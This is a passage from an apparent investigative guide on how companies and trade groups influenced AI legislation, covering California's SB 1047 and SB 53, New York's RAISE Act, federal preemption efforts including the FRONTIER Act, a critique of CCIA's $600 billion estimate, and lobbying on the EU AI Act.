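In the unclear case, the final bill let a developer use a model for "reasonable evaluation" before completing its safety assessment, which seems to solve the problem Anthropic raised. But the wording might already have been in the July 3 version, in which case Anthropic could not have won it with its letter later that month. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin's point-by-point summary of the August package, does not list the change, so an investigator would need to compare the versions of the bill directly. The bill was also amended again on August 22, the day after Anthropic's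 letter to Newsom.

### How much of this was Anthropic's doing

There is good evidence that Anthropic's letter affected the bill. The amendments came about three weeks after the letter, and Wiener said they took the company's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). His statement is stronger evidence than the timing alone, although he also had a reason to reassure a company whose support he wanted.

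The reasonable care clause is probably the closest match. Anthropic asked that the quality of a developer's plan be a factor in deciding whether it had taken reasonable care, and legislators added almost exactly that. They also let courts compare a developer's plan with those of similar developers, but this is weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence because the Senate committee's April analysis had already referred to the precautions and testing procedures of developers of comparable models.

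More than one party may have prompted some of the other changes. Andreessen Horowitz devoted a section of its August 2 letter to the perjury clause, which Anthropic had listed among its minor requests. The firm argued that company officers could not safely swear to the size of a risk that nobody knew how to measure, and that lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger. Anthropic asked publicly first, but either company might have persuaded Wiener, or he might have decided that the clause was not worth the trouble it caused. Calvin says that the pricing rules were removed in response to feedback from both start-ups and larger companies.

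Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors, so he had an interest in presenting the amendments as sensible responses to criticism. His summary is still useful because it explains the purpose of each change, and the bill's final text confirms most of it.

### What the other critics asked for

Trade groups had opposed the bill months before the August amendments. In a May 8 coalition letter published by SIIA (2024), a software industry association, they objected to a clause that required developers to determine that a model was safe before training it. They also wanted the federal government to handle the subject.

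Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, argued in a June letter to Wiener that the bill required companies to meet safety standards that did not exist and placed unrealistic duties on open-source developers, who release their models for others to download and modify. Wiener replied that the bill did not cover start-ups or ban open-source releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

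Concern about the bill's effect on open-source models was widespread. Start-ups complained in a letter that the bill would make developers partly responsible for what others built from their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. On August 8, Mozilla (2024), the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, joined two open-source AI groups in warning that parts of the bill would harm researchers and small businesses. Andreessen Horowitz, which had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, made a similar argument.

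| Critic | Main objections or requests | What happened in the final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Trade groups in the SIIA letter, May 8 | Leave the subject to the federal government; no safety determination before training | Still a state law; no such determination, but a safety plan before training |
| Meta, June | No accepted testing standards; unrealistic duties on open-source developers | Testing kept; "reasonable assurance" of safety softened to "reasonable care"; small fine-tuning projects exempted |
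| Andreessen Horowitz, August 2 | Arbitrary thresholds, perjury, shutdown orders, new liability, weak confidentiality | Perjury and explicit shutdown orders removed; plans and audit reports exempt from public records requests; shutdown capability and most new duties kept |
| Mozilla and open-source groups, August 8 | Harm to open-source research and small businesses | Permanent $10 million threshold for fine-tuning |
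| OpenAI (2024), August 21 | Regulate frontier models federally | Still a state law |

The fine-tuning threshold cannot be credited to one company. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had a commercial interest in open models, Mozilla had a public-interest argument for them, and Anthropic, which does not release its main models for download, had proposed the $10 million figure. Wiener said the amendments had addressed "core concerns from industry leaders" and accommodated the open-source community (Campus Technology, *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*, 2024), but he didn't say which change was for whom.

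OpenAI's letter came six days after the August amendments were announced, so it cannot have caused them. The company argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security and that federal agencies have the expertise to manage them. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to giving enforcement powers to state agencies, though it proposed no changes to particular clauses.

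A company that wants a veto may see little point in improving the bill. OpenAI might also have asked for amendments in private. In the same letter, it thanked Wiener for his staff's engagement "over the last several months", and there is no public record of what it asked for in those conversations. Anthropic looks more influential in this comparison partly because it published a list of its requests.

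OpenAI also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, who had written to Wiener two weeks earlier to oppose the bill. The committee's Democrats published her letter. When a company quotes a lawmaker who shares its view, an investigator should ask whether the company had briefed the lawmaker first, because the same argument might otherwise look like two independent objections.

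### Changes that made the bill stricter

Some changes went against the companies' interests. The June version of the bill had outside audits starting in 2028, but legislators moved the start date up to 2026 in the final version. They also made state rules for auditors binding and added fines for auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings. The companies had not asked for any of these changes in their letters.

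Anthropic listed the new auditing rules among its remaining concerns in August. It thought the rules could produce a good auditing system if the state implemented them well, but that vague language might distract auditors from the most serious risks. This is evidence that the August amendments did not give industry everything it wanted. Legislators dropped the proposed regulator and the threat of perjury charges, but they also moved the audits earlier and made them more demanding.

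The amendments did not win over most opponents either. In an August 19 letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), members of Congress acknowledged that legislators had amended the bill substantially but said its basic approach still had serious problems. The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 on August 28, and the Senate gave final approval 29 to 9 the next day, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, both from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

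### The veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the final bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Fortune's *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense technology industry lobbying campaign to defeat it. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

Readers can apply the same method to a veto message by comparing the governor's reasons with the arguments in the letters. Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill, as its opponents wanted, but rejected one of their main arguments. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, whereas OpenAI had told Wiener the opposite five weeks earlier.

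Newsom's first objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. No company had asked him to regulate smaller models. Andreessen Horowitz had also complained about the threshold, but out of fear that the bill would soon cover too many start-ups.

Newsom's other main objection was closer to Andreessen Horowitz's position. He said the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. The firm had argued that technology regulation usually begins when a company offers a product to consumers, not while it is still developing one. Newsom may have taken the idea from the firm, but the argument was also common among academics and other critics.

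Newsom also wrote that he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, so his veto message is hard to read as a simple endorsement of the companies' views. But governors choose which reasons to give in public, and a veto message is unlikely to mention donors, jobs or the wishes of senior Democrats in Congress. Newsom's calendar and his staff's emails would be better evidence of who persuaded him.

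### What SB 53 kept and dropped

The veto kept Anthropic's gains from becoming law. But the next year, SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to the bill, included some of the requests that legislators had refused in 2024.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns about these risks. Legislators left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its rules for computing providers, and its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. They also dropped the audits that an earlier version of SB 53 would have required from 2030.

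The deadline for reporting most incidents is 15 days, the figure Anthropic asked for in July 2024. The law also leaves the contents of the plan largely to the company, applies its whistleblower rules mainly to employees who work on serious risks, and does not require computing providers to identify their customers. These provisions are close to what Anthropic requested in its 2024 letter. An investigator who stopped tracking the requests after the veto would have recorded several of them as refused.

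SB 53 has no clause on liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its 2024 proposal. The company still endorsed the bill before it passed.

The law also lets the state accept compliance with some federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, a narrow form of the harmonisation OpenAI had suggested. This similarity does not show that OpenAI was responsible for the clause.

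Much of SB 53 may also have come from the expert group that Newsom set up after the veto. In June 2025, the group published a report favouring transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener drew on it when he amended the bill. Anthropic's letter may have influenced the experts, but to show this an investigator would need to read the comments they received and compare the report's drafts.

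### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed Alex Bores's RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to pass amendments in the new year. These amendments made the law much more like SB 53:

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as finally enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage, besides computing power | Model cost over $100 million to train | Developer has over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developer spent over $100 million training frontier models | Developer has over $500 million in yearly revenue |
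| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine for a developer's safety violation | 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for later violations | $1 million | $10 million, or $30 million for later violations | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

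New York's maximum fines fell by 90 percent after the legislature had voted. The original fines would have matched SB 1047's for a model with $100 million in computing costs. The final law also dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, but it kept the 72-hour deadline, so it is stricter than California's law on that point.

In New York, a governor can often get legislators to amend a bill in exchange for her signature. These negotiations are particularly hard to study because the important bargaining takes place after the last committee hearing, and often nobody publishes the drafts. An investigator who compared only the versions the legislature debated before June would miss the largest concessions.

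The changes went in the direction we would expect if companies had lobbied Hochul successfully, or if she simply wanted New York's rules to resemble California's, which she gave as a reason for the changes. An investigator could check the state's lobbying reports for the second half of 2025 to see which companies reported lobbying her office on the bill. Connecting one of them to the lower fines would still require a dated request or an account from someone who took part in the talks.

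### Other states in 2026

Connecticut's governor refused CCIA's request to veto the bill, which is some evidence against the idea that trade groups usually get what they want. But the association might have won smaller changes after it opposed the bill in committee, so an investigator should compare its testimony with the final text before concluding that it had no effect.

Colorado needs a different comparison because its 2024 law mainly concerned discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, rather than catastrophic risks from frontier models. xAI and the Justice Department sued before legislators replaced the law, so the relevant requests may be in court filings as well as in letters to legislators. If the new law dropped the specific duties that xAI had challenged and kept the others, that would be good evidence that the lawsuit influenced legislators. But Colorado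 businesses had criticised the law long before xAI sued, and legislators had already delayed it once. The positions that lobbyists reported to the state would help to separate the lawsuit's influence from that of the earlier criticism.

OpenAI and Anthropic both eventually endorsed Illinois's audit law, but a late endorsement is poor evidence of what a company had asked for. OpenAI may have backed the audits because it had won changes to them, because it preferred them to something stricter, or because it had come to think they were a good idea. Its earlier support for the liability shield is a more useful starting point, because an investigator can check whether any of the shield's wording ended up in the audit law.

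## Tracing influence on the federal attempt to override state AI laws

A company that cannot weaken a state bill can ask the federal government to override it. Since May 2025, supporters of preemption have pursued it through a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order, a White House proposal and two House proposals. None of these attempts has put preemption into statute.

| Date | Route | Effect on state law | Outcome |
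|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Budget bill | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | House passed it; Senate removed it 99 to 1 on July 1 |
| November–December 2025 | Yearly defence bill | Ban on state AI regulation | Failed |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits against states, and loss of some broadband money | Took effect, but repealed no state law |
| March 20, 2026 | White House framework for Congress | Override of laws that "impose undue burdens" | No statute |
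| June 4, 2026 | Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft | Three-year override of laws on AI development | Sponsors split it into separate bills |
| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Override in three areas of AI safety | No floor vote; one sponsor is rewriting it |

Such dates are worth checking against original documents. Lennett (2026) writes in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* that the House passed the moratorium in July 2025. But Alliance for the Future (2025), which supported the moratorium, wrote to Senate leaders on May 28 asking them to keep the language the House had already adopted. An investigator who used the July date might mistake lobbying of the Senate for lobbying of the House.

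### From the budget bill to the executive order

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate, instead of the 60 votes usually required to end debate. But under Senate rules, everything in such a bill must affect the budget. Senator Ted Cruz's first version of the moratorium mentioned federal broadband grants only in passing, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, raised concerns.

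Cruz then tied the ban more closely to the grants, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank that opposed the moratorium. The think tank argued that the new wording probably put the whole $42.5 billion broadband programme at risk, not just the $500 million the bill would add. Americans for Tax Reform, a conservative group, praised the committee for "threading the budgetary needle". But the change may also have given senators from rural states another reason to vote no.

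The 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium exaggerates the opposition to it. Only Senator Thom Tillis voted to keep it. Cruz voted to remove it, yet in December S&P Global (2025) still listed him as a supporter of a moratorium, along with President Trump and the US Chamber of Commerce. Supporters probably gave up once they knew they would lose, so the margin does not show how many senators the lobbyists had failed to persuade.

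Republican leaders next turned to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On November 18, 2025, Trump urged House Republicans to use it against state "overregulation", and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said they were considering it, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that this attempt also failed.

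Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose access to part of the federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Trump also used this one to ask Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

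Supporters of preemption began asking for less. In January, the coalition letter *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (Americans for Prosperity, 2026) asked only for a temporary override while Congress developed a national framework. The White House's March framework would have let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers, but it opposed creating a new federal AI regulator.

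The June draft, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, conceded more to the critics. It combined a three-year override with federal duties for developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including an outside audit every six months. The time limit resembles the January request, but a short limit is also an obvious compromise after the Senate rejected a ten-year override.

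### What Section 9(b) would do

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the safety part of the June draft. It would put the heaviest duties on the developers that spend the most on AI and let the Commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Section 9(b) of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside the three restricted subjects.

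The bill doesn't define "new". If it means duties created after the federal law takes effect, California's SB 53 would survive. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets, which suggests the sponsors meant to override existing laws too.

The federal duties apply only to frontier developers, but Section 9 defines an AI developer as almost anyone who builds, trains or owns a model. Its incident clause covers safety and security incidents involving any "AI model". A state might therefore be unable to require a small developer to report the theft of its model, even though the federal law would not require that report.

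The sponsors narrowed the override after seven weeks of feedback, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Section 9 covers a narrower range of subjects than the June draft, but it has no expiry date, while the June draft's override would have ended after three years. A company might reasonably prefer the permanent override even though it covers less.

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released her outline for turning the clause into floor preemption. A state law that differed from the federal one only by setting a shorter deadline for reporting incidents would clearly be more protective. The comparison would be harder if the state law also defined incidents more narrowly. Trahan had not released the full text by late November, so it was unclear how the bill would handle such cases.

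Under a floor, some supporters would also lose much of what they wanted, because developers would still have to follow the strictest state rules. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, backed the July bill because it offered uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to a release from Representative Jay Obernolte's office.

### Where companies, advocates and states stood

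The frontier developers disagreed about state AI regulation. OpenAI argued in 2024 that the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year moratorium in a New York Times essay in June 2025, and the company later endorsed SB 53. The investors behind Leading the Future spent money on elections to promote a single national approach.

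Trade groups were more united. CCIA, which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google according to CFO Dive, supported preemption throughout. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council backed the June draft.

Many trade groups complain about much more than frontier safety rules. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites California privacy rules on algorithms, which affect businesses that use AI in finance, employment and health care. He also reports that 65 percent of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting AI laws. The FRONTIER Act would leave in place most rules for businesses that use AI. This may be why CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill in July, although the office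 may not have asked it for a quote.

Safety and consumer groups objected more to preemption than to the federal duties. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the override in the June draft a "generational mistake", and his group ran ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Public Knowledge, a consumer group, criticised the June draft's preemption but supported the July bill. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, gave the July bill qualified support in a statement on Capitol Releases, but wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready.

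Trahan moved closer to these groups' position in July and again in November. The ads ran before she moved, but state lawmakers, unions and other Democrats were also criticising the draft. Outsiders will also have trouble finding out who asked for which change, because the sponsors took comments by email and Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act.

In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They predicted that technology companies would use the freeze in court to challenge state laws that Congress had meant to spare.

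By September, the disagreement over federal duties had narrowed. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, said large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits. But a company's support for audits doesn't reveal its position on Section 9(b).

### Where the $600 billion comes from

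CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) is a good example of lobbying evidence that anyone can check. It came out on November 28, 2025, while Congress was considering the defence bill amendment. It claimed that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion from 2026 through 2035, with $39 billion saved on contracts and $561 billion in extra tax revenue. It argued that official estimates of the amendment's cost should count these savings, which could pay for a $2,500 cheque to every adult citizen.

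CCIA based the smaller sum on the $1.3 trillion that the government would spend on professional services contractors over the decade. CCIA's own research found that workers using AI were 15 percent more productive, and the association assumed that preemption would increase AI adoption by 20 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 3 percent productivity gain, worth $39 billion if contractors pass it all on to the government.

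The multiplication is correct only if 20 more workers in 100 start using AI. About 26 percent of workers used generative AI at work in late 2024. If that share grew by a fifth, about five more workers in 100 would use it, and the saving would be closer to $10 billion.

CCIA based its tax revenue figure on Arnon (2025), *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a study by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon estimated that AI would make US economic output 1.5 percent larger by 2035. CCIA added this gain to the official forecast in roughly equal yearly steps, which produces about $3.2 trillion of extra output over the decade. Federal revenue has averaged 17.3 percent of output, and applying that share to the extra output gives $561 billion.

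Arnon's 1.5 percent is the difference between an economy with AI and one without it. CCIA mistakenly used the figure as the difference between an economy with preemption and one without it. Its calculation therefore assumes that state laws would eliminate the whole economic gain from AI for ten years, although CCIA writes only that they would slow adoption "significantly".

Arnon also gave a very preliminary estimate that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same period. CCIA attributed $561 billion in revenue to preemption alone. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since deficits also depend on spending, but it is hard to see how overriding state laws could be worth more to the Treasury than AI itself.

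The lost revenue depends almost entirely on how much of AI's benefit state laws would prevent, which CCIA didn't estimate. By CCIA's method, the loss would be about $56 billion if the laws prevented 10 percent of that benefit and less than $6 billion if they prevented 1 percent.

Two other assumptions matter less. Arnon expected AI to add little to growth at first and most in the early 2030s, so spreading the gain evenly counts some of the revenue too early. Filling in the years between Arnon's published figures suggests that this inflates the total by roughly a tenth. The fixed tax share is also doubtful, because the government generally taxes wages more heavily than investment income, and AI may shift income from workers to investors. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) describes a Yale model in which a slow AI boost to growth barely changes federal revenue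 in 2030, compared with CCIA's figure of $47 billion for that year.

CCIA called its estimate conservative because it used the lowest of four growth forecasts. That is a fair defence of the growth figure, but it does not justify crediting all of AI's forecast benefit to preemption.

The total also depends heavily on the method. Six months earlier, the same economist estimated savings of "up to" $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). He assumed a larger productivity gain then, 25 percent instead of 15, but counted a fixed $120 billion of extra output each year. In November he used a gain that grew every year, and the total more than doubled.

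CCIA is right that conflicting rules cost companies money. Researchers might get a better estimate by comparing AI adoption in similar states with and without AI laws, since CCIA counted ten states that enacted none in 2025. They would also need to identify which laws Congress was overriding. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted that year, and Section 9(b) would affect only a few of them, so the $600 billion figure doesn't measure the value of the FRONTIER Act.

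### Why Congress refused and the president acted

Lobbyists have to persuade many more people in Congress than at the White House. Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2025, so four defections could defeat the moratorium if every Democrat opposed it. The defence bill would in practice have needed Democratic votes. The executive order needed only the approval of Trump, who already supported preemption and whose AI adviser, David Sacks, was a technology investor. The same lobbying effort could therefore have failed in Congress and succeeded at the White House.

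Trump might also have signed the order without any lobbying. He had called for fewer state rules months earlier, and Congress had just failed to act.

The order was also much weaker than a statute. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a statement that federal law could override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's, but the privacy group EPIC replied that the agency had no such power. By late November, neither that theory nor the Justice Department's task force had led to a court ruling on preemption.

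Political pressure from the White House may have achieved more. In February 2026, its Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. The letter is good evidence of White House influence, but not of company influence unless an investigator can show that a company asked for the letter. Four months later, Fiefia defeated a sitting Republican state senator with 69.5 percent of the primary vote.

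Opposition within the Republican party best explains the moratorium's defeat. Republicans controlled both chambers, so Democrats could not have removed it alone. State officials and child-safety groups may have helped create that opposition. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among the moratorium's opponents.

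Later concessions suggest which objections mattered. In 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, proposed a bill that combined preemption with protections for children, creators and conservative speech. The White House framework and the FRONTIER Act both exempted child-protection laws. Drafters usually make concessions to answer objections that could lose them votes, so these concessions are better evidence of the child-safety groups' influence than the groups' own claims of victory. But the exemptions put little burden on frontier developers, which may be why sponsors offered them so readily.

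Public opinion probably made the moratorium harder to defend. In a 2026 Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites, 65 percent of Americans and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. People who hold that view might still prefer one federal law to 50 state laws, but the moratorium didn't include one. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a brief against the moratorium on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, said it would replace state laws "with nothing".

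These explanations overlap, so more than one may be right. An investigator could test them by listing the Republican senators who announced their opposition before July 1, 2025, and what each objected to. If most of them cited broadband money, the way Cruz rewrote the ban may have mattered more than any campaign against it.

Democrats were divided too. Trahan, Peters and Suhas Subramanyam supported the June draft, while Representative Ted Lieu and the other co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

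### The next Congress

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, so preemption is likely to pass only with substantial Democratic support. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's leading Democratic author, now wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might advance the bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

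The current bill expires when this Congress ends in January 2027. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. A new version will compete with stricter proposals, including one from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Democrats haven't settled who will lead their work on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would reduce their power.

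Companies still have considerable leverage. Even if every Democrat supports a bill, it will usually need at least four Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and overcoming a Trump veto would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Those Republicans could demand a fuller override of state law, and trade groups will presumably encourage them to. An investigator should save Trahan's November outline and compare it with each later text, because changing the definition of a "more protective" state law could easily weaken the floor without removing it.

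## Tracing influence on the European Union's AI Act

Outsiders can see more of the lobbying on the European Union's AI Act than of that on the FRONTIER Act. EU institutions sometimes release companies' proposed amendments and officials' meeting notes in response to public records requests, from which Congress is exempt. But the final bargaining over the AI Act took place in private.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each wrote their own version. The three then agreed on a final text in closed negotiations called trilogues, and the Act became law in 2024. It puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Much of the lobbying concerned whether the Act should impose separate duties on general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT.

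### What outsiders can see

The EU's Transparency Register lists organisations that lobby EU institutions, along with their yearly budgets and staff. Organisations report their spending in ranges, so the figures are less exact than American ones. *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure* explains that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and Germany's LobbyControl, add up the lowest value in nearly every range. By their count, the technology industry's spending rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. Meta spent the most, at €10 million, according to *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025). These totals cover all EU lobbying by technology companies, including on privacy and competition. *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026) gives a larger figure of €381.7 million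 for 2026, which also includes energy, chemicals and other industries.

The Commission publishes records of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) identified 97 meetings on AI in 2023, as of that autumn. Of these, 84 (87 percent) were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with researchers. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later gave an industry share of 78 percent for 2023 without explaining the difference. The later figure may cover the whole year.

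The same study found 277 meetings on AI reported by members of the European Parliament, two-thirds of them with industry. The count is incomplete because until late 2023 only members with a leading role on a bill or committee had to publish their meetings. It also excludes any meeting whose entry did not mention AI, such as one listed as "digital policy."

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, which affects how it describes these numbers more than the numbers themselves. Anyone can check the meeting lists, which show who got access. But both Google and a start-up that wants stricter rules for Google count as industry.

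Anyone can also ask the Commission for its records of a meeting and any papers the lobbyist left behind. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer, or 30 if it extends the deadline, but it can take much longer. *Tech industry lobby meetings with the cabinet of Commissioner McGrath* (Hoedeman, 2025) shows that the Commission was still discussing a late-May request in mid-July.

### What stays hidden

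Individual members of Parliament do not have to release papers from their meetings. Lobbying of the Council is even harder to trace, because companies often go through national ministries, and the EU Register does not cover most of those contacts. National freedom of information laws can help. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Swedish government for lobbying papers and received some that Google, Microsoft and Meta had written. Meta's ran to 134 pages and copied the format of the negotiators' working document, with a column for "Meta's suggestion" where the agreed text would go.

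The group also argues that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the trilogues. On October 13, 2023, Microsoft wrote to governments that the Act should focus on "the most capable category of models", four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models. Microsoft may well have known about the negotiations, but the wording alone is weak evidence, since Google had already asked for a focus on "the most capable foundation models" in early September.

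Industry can also exert hidden influence by helping to write the technical standards that describe how companies can comply with the Act. An anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that consultants can join the standards bodies without disclosing their clients.

### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels. That September, the company sent the Commission and the Council a seven-page paper. Its existence became public in June 2023, when TIME published it with *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), after a series of document requests. The copy carries a Commission reference number dated May 2023, so an investigator searching for documents registered in 2022 could have missed it.

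Perrigo compares the paper with Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023, which he calls the Act's "final text". The table instead uses the law as adopted in 2024, with the same method as for the state bills.

| Request by OpenAI | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose systems from the high-risk rules if the provider bans high-risk uses, checks for misuse and tries to prevent it | Not high-risk by default, but separate duties for general-purpose models | Partly granted |
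| Drop an amendment making systems high-risk if their output could pass for human work, and rely on labelling rules | Amendment dropped, labelling rules kept | Granted |
| Allow safety updates without a new official assessment | Exception for changes planned in the first assessment, but not for safety updates in general | Mostly refused |
| Limit the high-risk label in education and hiring to systems with a material impact on people's opportunities | Broad categories kept, with an exemption for many systems that do not materially influence decisions | Partly granted |
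| Let the Commission remove uses from the high-risk list | Allowed | Granted |

The Czech government proposed the last change in July 2022, while it chaired the Council. OpenAI's paper endorsed that existing proposal, so the change should not be credited to OpenAI.

The second is the closest match. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a civil liberties network, told TIME, "They got what they asked for." The exemption for minor uses in education and hiring is also close to OpenAI's request, though other companies had long wanted more flexible high-risk categories.

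A few months after receiving the paper, the Council adopted a position that still applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. In March 2023, Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Members of Parliament reported 67 meetings on AI that month, the most of any month that year. By June, Parliament had replaced the proposal with a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", its term for powerful models with many possible uses. OpenAI supported this change but was probably one influence among several. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied against treating such models as high-risk, and the conservative member Axel Voss had objected that the proposal would cover harmless activities.

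OpenAI told TIME that it had written the paper at policymakers' request and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Its public calls for regulation are consistent with some of the requests in the paper. A company can want a licence for very dangerous models and still think that software for drafting job adverts needs no special scrutiny. But in the paper OpenAI asked for lighter duties on its own products, a request it was not making in public.

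### Mistral and the three governments

Parliament's June 2023 text would have required developers of foundation models to identify and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. That month, 150 European companies signed an open letter against it. Cédric O, France's former digital minister, helped organise the letter while advising Mistral, a French AI start-up founded that spring.

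On November 18, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper asking the EU to leave foundation models to codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reported that the governments wanted no sanctions at first. They would have kept strict rules for high-risk applications built on the models.

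Negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. The governments and companies had mixed success:

| Request | Who made it | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes of conduct instead of binding rules | France, Germany, Italy | Binding duties, with a voluntary code as one way to comply | Mostly refused |
| No sanctions at first | France, Germany, Italy | No fines for model developers until August 2026, a year after their duties began | Partly granted |
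| Regulate applications and not models | Aleph Alpha, a German start-up | Both regulated | Refused |
| Drop references to independent experts | Microsoft | Testing required for the most capable models, but not by outsiders | Granted |
| No disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft | Public summary of training data required | Refused |

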